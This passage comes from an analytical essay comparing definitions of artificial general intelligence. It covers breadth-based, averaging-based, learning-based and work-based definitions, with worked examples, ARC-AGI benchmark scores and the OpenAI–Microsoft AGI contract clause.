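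Burnell and colleagues are less clear about physical abilities. They include motor control in their faculty of generation, but they leave touch and smell out of this first version because the importance of these senses for intelligence is unclear, and they note that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. They do not state whether a system with no body would score lower on motor control. If it did, it could fall below the human median in generation and so fail to match human generality by their standard. This would be an odd result for a framework about cognition, and they may not have intended it. All three frameworks are mainly about thinking, so they support "cognitive" in the reference works' definition better than "virtually all".

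### Two systems with the same average

Suppose testers score two systems out of 100 in ten domains. System A scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in memory, while System B scores 90 in all ten. Both average 90. Whether either is AGI depends on S and on what score counts as human-level in a domain.

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 90 | Passes | Passes |
| At least 80 in most domains | Passes | Passes |
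| At least 80 in virtually all domains | Unclear (9 of 10) | Passes |
| At least 80 in all domains | Fails | Passes |
| 100 in most domains | Passes | Fails (0 of 10) |
| 100 in virtually all domains | Unclear (9 of 10) | Fails |
| 100 in all domains | Fails | Fails |

With a pass mark of 80 in each domain, B does at least as well as A under every wording. With a pass mark of 100, A meets "most" and B meets none. Changing the pass mark can therefore reverse the order of the two systems while the words "most", "virtually all" and "all" stay the same. Under the official rule of Hendrycks and colleagues, neither system is AGI.

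It is unclear whether System A meets a "virtually all" definition, because nobody has said whether nine out of ten domains is enough. If the threshold is 95 percent, A fails, because with only ten domains it would have to pass all of them. If the testers had used 100 narrower domains and A had failed only four, it would pass.

The example also depends on counting domains instead of tasks. The reference works define AGI by tasks, such as preparing a tax return, while Hendrycks, Burnell and their colleagues mostly test abilities, such as memory, that many tasks require. A system with no memory of yesterday could still translate a letter, but it would have trouble teaching a student over a term or managing a building project. If 60 percent of human cognitive tasks require remembering something from an earlier day, System A can do at most 40 percent of them, so it would not meet even a definition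 that requires only "most" tasks. We don't know the real percentage. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance on real-world tasks.

Jagged AI abilities, strong on some tasks and weak on others, make this problem hard to avoid. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a definition requiring expert performance on all tasks remains coherent however jagged AI is, because a jagged system has not met it yet. Softer wordings are less clear, since a system that is better than humans in 80 percent of domains could be close to AGI or far from it, depending on the other 20 percent. But requiring "all" tasks lets one trivial failure disqualify a system.

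People have uneven abilities too, but they often work around their weaknesses. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) contrasts a student who procrastinates, gets a bad mark and then studies harder with an AI coding assistant that kept proposing invalid chess positions, although it could easily have written a program to check them. The paper attributes the assistant's failure to a lack of metacognition. If that is right, a gap in one ability may hurt a machine's performance more than a person's, and a machine whose measured abilities match a person's may still not perform like one.

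Performance can also be uneven within a single domain. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model can answer one question correctly, then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. System B's score of 90 in mathematics could mean that it reliably fails one kind of problem, or that it unpredictably gets a tenth of all problems wrong. A user could avoid only the first weakness, but neither an average nor a ten-part profile would show which one the system has.

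### Objections to averaging

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strengths compensate for weaknesses, so a system could look general while failing completely at reasoning or memory. He proposes a score that punishes imbalance. It uses the generalized mean, a family of averages controlled by a number p. For domain scores s₁ to sₙ, the formula is:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

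When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p gets smaller, low scores count for more. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so Fourati uses the geometric mean there, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. At p = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is close to zero if any score is. As p falls further, the result approaches the system's lowest score. Fourati calculates the mean for all values of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results.

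System B gets 90 for every value of p, so its final score is 90. System A gets 90 when p is 1, 81 when p is 0.5 and almost nothing when p is −1. Its final score is a little under 40. When Fourati scores the real models this way, GPT-4 falls from 27 percent to 7 percent and GPT-5 from 58 percent to 24 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues later lowered GPT-5's starting score to 57 percent.

These numbers depend on some fairly arbitrary choices. A score of zero would make the formula fail for negative p, so Fourati replaces it with one millionth of a point. System A's geometric mean is then about 16. It would be 63 if he had used one point instead, although hardly anyone would see a meaningful difference between memory scores of one point and one millionth of a point. Fourati also notes that 24 percent is close to what versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar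 puzzles. This is weak support, since percentages from unrelated tests can agree by coincidence.

A better defense of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is that its pass mark is 100 percent, and an average of ten scores can reach 100 only if all ten scores are 100. Averaging therefore cannot cause a system to count as AGI when it shouldn't. It affects only how close a system appears to be. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with 90 percent overall but zero for memory storage would suffer from a kind of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. So Fourati's objection is a good one against the headline "57 percent of the way to AGI", but it does not apply to the definition.

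Reynolds criticizes the equal weights, arguing that speed and memory should not count the same, because a slow system can still learn and reason, whereas a system that retains nothing lacks something essential to intelligence. As an illustration, he suggests weights based partly on how strongly each ability is related to g in humans, which he presents as a starting point for others to revise. Reasoning gets 14 percent, general knowledge 13 and speed only 6. But long-term memory storage gets 7, less than under equal weights, which is the opposite of what his main example seems to call for. Under his weights, GPT-5 would rise from 57 to about 64, and System A would rise from 90 to 93 if the domain it lacks is memory storage. A minimum score in each domain can directly express the idea that an ability is indispensable, whereas weights can do so only if the pass mark is too high for a system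 to reach without that ability.

His other complaint is that Hendrycks and colleagues test each ability only once. A system might score 70 in reasoning today and 30 on similar problems tomorrow, after it has lost the context of the first session. He would repeat the tests after a delay and under changed conditions, and measure how stable the profile is. This is a sensible addition to L, because we don't usually say that people can do something if they did it once but can't repeat it.

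### Which tools a system may use

Hendrycks and colleagues do not give a system credit for "capability contortions", their term for using one strength to hide a weakness. Their main example is a language model that keeps an enormous amount of text in its working memory because it cannot store anything permanently. Another is a model that searches the internet because it cannot reliably recall what it learned in training.

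It's hard to say which aids should count as contortions. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, using their skill with language to make up for weak reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in a mode that allows this and did not mark it down. A future system might also consist of several programs, none of them impressive alone, with a shared database as its memory. Disconnecting the database to test the "real" system would be like testing a person's memory after removing part of the brain. Such a system might do every cognitive task that people do and still fail the test. A score of 100 percent could then be sufficient for AGI but not necessary, and a definition needs conditions that are both.

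Hendrycks and colleagues offer a partial answer, arguing that relying on huge amounts of temporary text takes a lot of computation and stops working when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. If so, a good test of long tasks would expose the weakness even if the workaround were allowed. But heavy use of computation alone is not a reason to deny that a system can do something.

Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and to give the human participants the same tools. They admit that this makes it harder to measure a particular ability, since a system that looks up historical dates demonstrates search, not memory. Their approach still fits the reference works' definition better, because that definition is about which tasks a machine can do, whether or not it uses tools.

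### Human tests and machine minds

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of evidence for this, including whether the test covers the whole ability and whether its scores agree with other measures of it. IQ tests have a great deal of such evidence, but nearly all of it comes from humans. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that tests from psychology might not be valid for computers and said researchers should check this first.

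We can learn a lot about people from a short test because someone who is good at one task is usually good at similar ones. Someone who can remember and rearrange a list of spoken digits, for example, can usually do the same with written ones, so there is little need to test both. GPT-5, by contrast, got full marks for working memory with text and none with sound, which Hendrycks and colleagues found because they tested the two separately. But no test can check everything, and testers who assume that a machine's success on one task carries over to similar tasks are relying on a pattern observed in humans.

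Some evidence suggests that AI models show a similar pattern. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated AI models like people taking an IQ test, with standard AI benchmarks as the parts of the test. Among 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, covering mathematics, programming, and general and scientific knowledge, those that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on all of them. A single factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 60 percent in typical human studies.

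These correlations are weaker evidence of a shared ability than they seem. Human test-takers are a sample from a population, but AI models are released in sequence, and each is meant to improve on earlier ones. Newer models therefore tend to do better on every test, which produces strong correlations even if the abilities are unrelated. Companies also train their models on similar data and tune them to do well on known benchmarks. Krakauer compared separate periods using four benchmarks and found that the single factor's share fell from 92 percent for models from early 2023 to early 2024 to 64 percent for those released from September 2024 onward. The later group contained only four models, so he treats the decline as tentative. If it is real, the models' abilities became less closely correlated, and testers should be more careful about inferring one from another.

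Krakauer also points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean the tendency of abilities to rise and fall together, not the number of abilities someone has. A group of very weak systems could show general intelligence in this sense if the systems that were slightly better at arithmetic were also slightly better at reading. Krakauer concludes that AI models do exhibit general intelligence in strictly psychometric terms, but this does not establish whether they can do most of what humans do. A psychologist who saw the phrase "artificial general intelligence" unexplained could therefore reasonably take it to mean something other than the ability to do virtually all human cognitive tasks.

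## Definitions based on learning and adaptation

Many researchers who study general intelligence hold that intelligence is the ability to cope with what is new. They think breadth definitions are wrong to start from tasks, whether the tasks come from a benchmark, an IQ test or a general sense of what people do all day. In their view, a list of things a system can already do measures only what intelligence has produced, and that intelligence may have been the programmers' rather than the system's. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) appeals to how we judge children, since people are more likely to call a child gifted for learning fast than for knowing many facts.

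This disagreement is older than the term AGI. In 1968 Marvin Minsky described AI as making machines do things that would require intelligence if humans did them, which is close in spirit to a definition based on breadth. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) contrasts this with John McCarthy's view, as paraphrased by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, that AI was about getting machines to handle tasks that were new to them and that nobody had prepared them for.

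### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the most abstract definition of this kind. It condenses many informal definitions into one phrase, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expresses that phrase as a formula. Shane Legg had suggested the name AGI a few years earlier, and Marcus Hutter had developed a mathematical theory of ideal learning agents.

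In their setup, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well things are going. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up each time two coins land. Guessing one head every time is best if the coins are fair, but a good learner would notice biased coins and change its guess. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it has to find out. The formula is:

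Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent and Υ (upsilon) is its universal intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit. Some weighting is necessary because E is infinite, and Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

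Suppose there were only two environments, A with a shortest program of 3 bits and B with one of 6 bits. A would then have a weight of 1/8 and B a weight of 1/64.

| Agent | Reward in A | Reward in B | Plain average | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2/8 + 1.0/64 = 0.041 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6/8 + 0.4/64 = 0.081 |

The specialist has the higher unweighted average, but the generalist has twice the universal intelligence because it does better in the simpler environment. Legg and Hutter make the same point with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. It earned a very high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost nothing elsewhere, so its universal intelligence was very low.

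The formula therefore requires far more extreme breadth than any list of human tasks, but it makes no reference to humans. It gives most of the weight to very simple environments, and an environment whose shortest program is 100 bits longer than another's gets about 10^30 times less weight. Any program that described drafting a contract or teaching history would be very long, so success at such tasks would add almost nothing to the total. Legg and Hutter even wonder whether humans would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialized for processing sensory input. A system could therefore be far more intelligent than a person by this measure without being able to do most of what people do.

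Another problem is that the measure depends on the choice of reference computer, because a program's length varies with the computer it runs on. If another reference computer reversed the two lengths in the example, so that A took 6 bits and B took 3, the specialist would score higher, by 0.128 to 0.059. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that rankings can change this way, but expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines and simple reference computers. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, is more critical, because the right choice of reference computer can make any software agent score as optimal. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. No program can compute K exactly, so Legg and Veness (2011) developed an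 approximate test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, a former Google researcher, thinks that AI research went wrong by treating skill as a sign of intelligence. We can infer that a strong human chess player is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used some general ability to learn it, but we can't infer this about a machine. Deep Blue played chess at the top level using methods that were useful for little besides similar board games, although many people in the 1970s had thought that a program would need something like the full range of human reasoning to do so.

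According to Chollet, developers can give a system skill at a task by building in knowledge of the task, which he calls priors, or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. For example, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat top human players after 45,000 years of play. But it could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

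Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. His full formula averages over all the tasks within some scope. Leaving out the averaging and the probabilities, each task contributes:

value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Value is how much we care about the task, and skill is how well the system performs after it finishes learning. Generalization difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of a good solution that the system could not get from its starting knowledge together with the simplest solution to its practice examples. Priors are the share of the solution the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it took in while learning.

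Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar card game and end up playing equally well. For both, let value and skill each be 1, generalization difficulty 0.6 and priors 0.1. If the first system needs 0.2 units of experience, its score is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2), or 2. If the second needs 0.8 units, its score is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.8), or about 0.67. If programmers give a third system a complete strategy for the game, its generalization difficulty is close to zero, and so is its score, no matter how well it plays.

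Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet ties his measure to humans. He argues that no intelligence is general in an absolute sense. People easily find short routes across a map, for example, but do badly at finding the longest one, and they can hardly reason about four-dimensional shapes. He uses "general" AI to mean AI whose scope and efficiency are comparable to ours. So he disagrees with the breadth definition mainly about what a system must do with human tasks, and much less about which tasks matter.

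Chollet says that many definitions of intelligence may be valid and that his is not meant to achieve broad consensus. He also complains that the AI community of 2019 still compared machines with humans by their skill at particular tasks. Both remarks suggest that he was trying to change how his field thought rather than describe its existing usage. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that the ordinary idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one way intelligence shows itself.

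### Adapting with too little knowledge

Pei Wang, one of the first researchers in the AGI community, defines intelligence as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". An emergency doctor, for example, has to decide before all the test results are in and can't consider every possible illness. Wang's reasoning system, NARS, works with uncertain and incomplete information and revises its beliefs as new evidence arrives. Under Wang's definition, a program that finds the best answer by checking every possibility isn't showing intelligence, because it succeeds only when there is time to check everything.

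Legg and Hutter call such conditions on resources either superfluous or wrong. If limits are a fact of nature, a definition does not need to mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to say that the machines built with it were not intelligent. We also would not call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

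In *What is Meant by AGI?*, Bowen Xu (2024) tried to give a minimal definition that the community could agree on. Xu starts from the axioms that anything intelligent can learn and that it has limited memory and speed, "both in practice and in theory". From these, Xu defines an AGI as a computer that adapts to an open environment with limited computational resources and satisfies "certain principles". An open environment is one that may change in ways the system has never met. Xu deliberately leaves the principles unspecified because researchers disagree about whether they should cover perception, reasoning, planning, emotion or nothing at all.

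Even this minimal definition excludes some of the views it was meant to include. Hutter's theory describes a perfect agent called AIXI, which considers every environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence, but it isn't intelligent under Xu's second axiom. Xu also acknowledges that his definition of general intelligence is almost equivalent to Wang's, so it may describe agreement within one school better than agreement across the field.

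Xu's definition sets no human standard either. A modest robot that kept adapting to unfamiliar places might satisfy it, depending on the principles the definition leaves unspecified, though the robot could do very few of the things people do. Xu lists four earlier descriptions of AGI from the community, including the original goal of AI research and systems not designed for specific problems. None of the four mentions matching humans across cognitive tasks. The list is useful evidence of how the term is used, because Xu was trying to report what his colleagues already meant by it.

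In a 2014 survey of the field, Goertzel described general intelligence as achieving a variety of goals in a variety of contexts. He said a generally intelligent system should handle problems quite different from those its creators anticipated, and should transfer what it learns from one context to another. He mentioned human-level scope only as an example of sufficient breadth. As in his 2007 work with Pennachin, he used the word "variety" and did not specify a number of tasks.

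Generality can also be defined in a way that has little to do with matching human ability. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo et al., 2021) separates generality from capability. Suppose there are 100 tasks, ten at each of ten levels of difficulty. One agent solves only the 50 tasks in the lower five levels, and another solves five tasks at every level. Both solve 50 tasks, so they have equal capability, but the first is much more general because it solves every task up to a certain difficulty. By this measure, a young child could be highly general, and an AI model that performs unevenly across tasks of similar difficulty could be highly capable without being very general.

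Michael Timothy Bennett of the Australian National University sets an unusual human standard, treating AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such a system would have to plan useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance exploring against acting on what it already knows. Bennett considers comparisons with human performance over many tasks intuitive but "anthropocentric and hard to quantify". He calls one system more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and more, so his account of adaptation depends on the range of tasks a system can complete. His view differs from a breadth definition in also counting how quickly, and with how few resources, a system adapts.

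### Putting Chollet's view to the test

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, as a test to go with his definition. Each puzzle in the first version shows about three pairs of small coloured grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and none requires language or school knowledge, so neither built-in knowledge nor practice should help much. A second version in 2025 used harder puzzles of the same kind, which take people about 300 seconds on average to solve, compared with about 30 seconds for the first version.

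*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the third version, a set of small video games without instructions. A player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, counts a system as AGI if it can learn any skill that people can learn, and with equal efficiency. "Any skill" is broader than "virtually all" and isn't limited to cognitive skills, so this definition is based on learning but covers as wide a range as definitions based on breadth.

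A system's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many moves it uses compared with a person. If a person needed 10 moves to finish a level and the system needed 20, the system gets (10/20)², or 25 percent. If it needed 100 moves, it gets 1 percent. Later levels count more than early ones. Ten members of the public were tested on each game, and the human figure is the median player's move count among those who finished the level. The foundation counts a game as solvable by humans if at least two of the ten finished it, so its report that humans can solve every game does not mean that a typical person could finish them all.

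| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Contest winner | About 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best contest result | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Contest winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Contest winner | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, adapted setup | 99.9% |
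| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, standard setup | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, adapted setup | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Contest winner | 72.56% |

The scores up to March 2026 are from *ARC-AGI-3*, and the September scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the December contest results and the 100 percent score. The 70.3 percent is ARC Prize's figure, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four leading models that the foundation listed when it released the games, so the best result rose from half a percent to a perfect score in about eight months.

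In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it keeps. The adapted setup also preserves its private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long sessions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If AGI is defined by learning, the adapted score is probably the better guide to what the model can do, because a human player also keeps her train of thought between moves and the two settings aren't specific to these games. The standard setup has the advantage of treating every company's models alike.

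These models learn new games more efficiently than people do by the test's measure, which counts only moves. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96 percent of levels. The scores leave out computation and everything the model knew beforehand. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $19,000, while a person can finish most of the games in a few minutes. Chollet's formula divides by priors as well as experience, and nobody has measured the priors of a model that has learned from a large part of the internet.

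Prior knowledge had already affected results on the earlier versions. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour for each number in an ARC puzzle, although the prompt never mentioned ARC or the colours. The foundation concluded that such puzzles were well represented in the model's training data, and that companies could have produced millions of similar ones for training. It therefore made the private games quite different from the public ones.

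The AGI Society reports that ARC Prize warns against taking a saturated ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI. The warning follows from the foundation's definition, since a few dozen puzzle games are a small sample of the skills a human can acquire. Aguilera Briones also worries that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. A model that learned every such game quickly might still be slow to learn how to calm an angry customer. The scores are good evidence that some systems learn well in one kind of new situation, but they can't show whether those systems are AGI, even by Chollet's definition.

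### Could a system with fixed skills be AGI?

The main argument against breadth definitions uses an imaginary system that can do every task on a long list of human cognitive tasks but can't learn anything. If the tax law changed, for example, it would keep filling in the old forms. According to Xu's first axiom, this system isn't intelligent, so it can't be an AGI. If it satisfies the breadth definition, then that definition is wrong.

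One could reply that learning is itself a cognitive task, so a system with fixed skills would fail part of any complete list of human cognitive tasks. Chollet's argument is compatible with this reply. He writes that a task can demonstrate intelligence only if it is a "meta-task" that involves acquiring skills across a broad range of tasks, and that meta-task belongs on a complete list.

Definitions based on breadth often include learning explicitly. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers about GPT-4, requires broad abilities at or above human level, including "the ability to learn from experience" (quoted in Xu). Morris et al. count learning new skills as part of generality, and Hendrycks et al. and Burnell et al. both test for learning or memory.

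How well the reply works depends on how many tasks the definition requires. If four of 100 cognitive tasks need new learning and our fixed system can do the other 96, it meets a definition that requires "virtually all" tasks, taken to mean 95 percent, but not one that requires "all". If 30 of the tasks need learning, it meets only a definition that requires "most". The second case seems more realistic, because much ordinary work involves remembering and adjusting to what happened last week. So the objection counts against Wikipedia's "most or all" and similar wordings, has much less force against "virtually all", and has none against "all".

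A defender of the learning view could answer with a thought experiment from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a computer that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a gigantic table. The table could have a separate entry for every possible conversation history, so the machine would seem to learn. After someone explained a new card game, it would look up the entry for a conversation containing that explanation and find a sensible move. It could pass every learning task on the list this way.

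Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine would be intelligent, because they "simply do not care" whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. Under Chollet's formula, the machine would score close to zero because its makers built in all the solutions from the start. The two best-known formal definitions in the learning tradition thus lead to opposite conclusions, and Legg and Hutter agree here with people who define AGI by what a system can do.

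However, nobody could build the table. A message of 125 characters is about 1,000 bits, so a table with one entry for every possible message of that length would need about 10^301 entries. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Any physical machine that coped with the full range of new situations people face would have to work out most of its responses as the situations arose. The thought experiment shows that "can do virtually all cognitive tasks" and "is intelligent" differ in meaning, at least for people who share Chollet's intuition, but we would never have to classify such a machine in practice.

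Chollet's argument is more persuasive against tests than against definitions. Once developers know which tasks a test contains, they can get a high score by building in knowledge of those tasks or training the system on them. The score is then weak evidence of how well the system would do on other tasks. This is a good reason to test systems on tasks they have never seen, as Burnell and colleagues propose, but it doesn't show that AGI means the ability to learn. Someone who defined AGI as the ability to do virtually all cognitive tasks would also want unseen tasks, because a system's score on tasks it has practiced is a poor estimate of its performance across all of them.

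It has also become less clear which systems have fixed skills. Xu wrote in 2024 that typical machine learning systems show intelligence during training but none when tested afterwards, because they have stopped adapting. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that takes notes as it plays the test games, without training its network on them. It records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and small programs worth reusing, and reads these files later. It scored 75.56 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 contest's public leaderboard. Xu roughly defines adaptation as an improvement in performance caused by a change inside the system. If learning means the same thing, this system learns, as long as its files count as part of it.

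Even a system that had really stopped learning could still count as intelligent. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) measures learning efficiency separately from what a system has already acquired, and concludes that a system that is no longer learning has "zero current acquisition efficiency, not zero intelligence". Similarly, a retired judge who can no longer form new memories may still reason brilliantly about the law she knows, and we would say that she has lost an important ability but is still intelligent.

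### How much disagreement remains

The two kinds of definition still differ on a machine that learns as well as a person but has so far learned little, since only a learning definition would already count it as AGI. The difference is mostly in timing, because the machine would satisfy both definitions once it had the necessary experience.

Efficiency makes a more lasting difference. A model might be able to learn any job but need 10,000 examples where a person needs ten. If its maker collected the examples and retrained it every month, it might be able to do virtually all existing cognitive tasks at any given time, lagging behind people only on very recent ones. It would probably be AGI by the reference works' definition, but clearly not by ARC Prize's. A company could conceivably build such a model, unlike Block's table, so the choice of definition could matter in practice.

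The learning definitions also differ a good deal among themselves.

| Source | What the system has to do | Compared with humans? | Do resources count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Earn reward across all computable environments | No | No, apart from how fast it learns from data |
| Wang | Adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources | No | Yes |
| Xu | Adapt to an open environment and satisfy unspecified principles | No | Yes |
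| ARC Prize | Acquire any skill a human can | Yes | Yes |
| Bennett | Adapt as generally as a scientist | Yes, with scientists | Yes |

The definitions from Legg and Hutter, Wang and Xu do not use a human standard, so a system could meet them and still be useless at most human tasks. This makes them real alternatives to the breadth definition. ARC Prize and Bennett do use a human standard, and a machine that satisfied either of their definitions could probably learn to do most of what the reference works require. A count of scholarly definitions could defensibly group these two with either the breadth definitions or the learning ones.

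These authors' remarks on how others use the term give the breadth definition some support. Bennett opens his survey by asking readers to picture "a machine endowed with human intellect", and calls this AGI "in its most simplistic form" before he argues for something else. He evidently expected readers to compare AGI with humans already. But having human intellect isn't the same as being able to do virtually all cognitive tasks, and Xu, writing for the same research community a year earlier, thought its members had never defined the term clearly.

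## Definitions based on paid work, and what expert surveys ask

Work-based definitions of AGI start from whether a machine can do a person's job. A company that wants to know whether a machine could replace its bookkeeper, for example, needs to know whether the books would be right, and a puzzle score or a profile of ten mental abilities is little help with that. These definitions appeal partly because employers already judge every day whether someone can do a job. Most people are also likely to notice advanced AI mainly through the jobs it takes over, regardless of how it works internally.

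### From Nilsson's employment test to OpenAI's charter

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, made the best-known early proposal in a 2005 article called "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" He wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test". AI programs would have to be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and researchers could track progress by the fraction of jobs machines could do. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* treats the coffee test as a special case of the employment test. The jobs Nilsson listed in his lecture slides include computer programmer and financial examiner, but also housekeeping cleaner.

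Nilsson's test requires only that machines be able to automate the jobs, not that anyone actually hand the jobs over to them. *What is AGI?*, a 2013 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that he chose this standard partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. The post leans toward his test as a working definition of AGI and suggests giving machines a vocational exam for each job on a standard list. It calls this a bit unfair, since probably no single person could pass all the exams.

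In his article, Nilsson claimed that achieving human-level AI would imply that machines could do "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay". This is a consequence of human-level AI and not quite its meaning, because thousands of separate narrow programs might also do most of those tasks. Nilsson explicitly did not want that, and argued for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of thousands of jobs. His test therefore uses paid work to measure human-level AI, which he described largely in terms of learning.

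The AGI community took up Nilsson's idea. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) reports the results of a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee. Its twelve authors, including Goertzel, thought human intelligence too varied for a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI, and adopted Nilsson's statement as the best "pragmatic, high-level goal" they could agree on. But they describe the final destination as a system that could learn, replicate and possibly exceed human performance "in the full breadth of cognitive and intellectual abilities". They hoped to use paid work to measure that breadth. This supports the reference works better than anything in Xu's list of earlier descriptions from the same community.

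OpenAI's 2018 charter turned this measure into a definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Unlike Nilsson, the charter requires the systems to be autonomous and to do better than people instead of just as well. It drops his condition that they be educable. The plural "systems" also leaves open whether a collection of specialized programs would count.

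OpenAI's wording has varied. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work or tasks. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) summed up the change as "Less AGI, more power question".

### A profit threshold in a contract

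When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it intended to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the two companies therefore needed a way to tell when AGI had arrived. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported on documents describing their 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

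In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) call AGI a vague term but acknowledge that this threshold is precise. However, profit depends on more than what a machine can do. OpenAI's system might never earn $100 billion if a rival gave away an equally capable one, while a narrow program that was exceptionally good at finding oil could conceivably earn that much.

The threshold no longer seems to have any effect. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, and a joint statement in February 2026 said that the contractual definition had not changed. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement again. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI's revenue-share payments will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft's licence, now non-exclusive, runs through 2032. Willison concludes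 that the AGI clause is dead. This is an inference, because Microsoft's statement never mentions AGI, but none of the terms it lists still depends on AGI.

The clause is poor evidence of scholarly usage because parties to a contract can define a word however they like. They usually do so because the word's ordinary meaning would not settle a dispute.

### What the surveys asked

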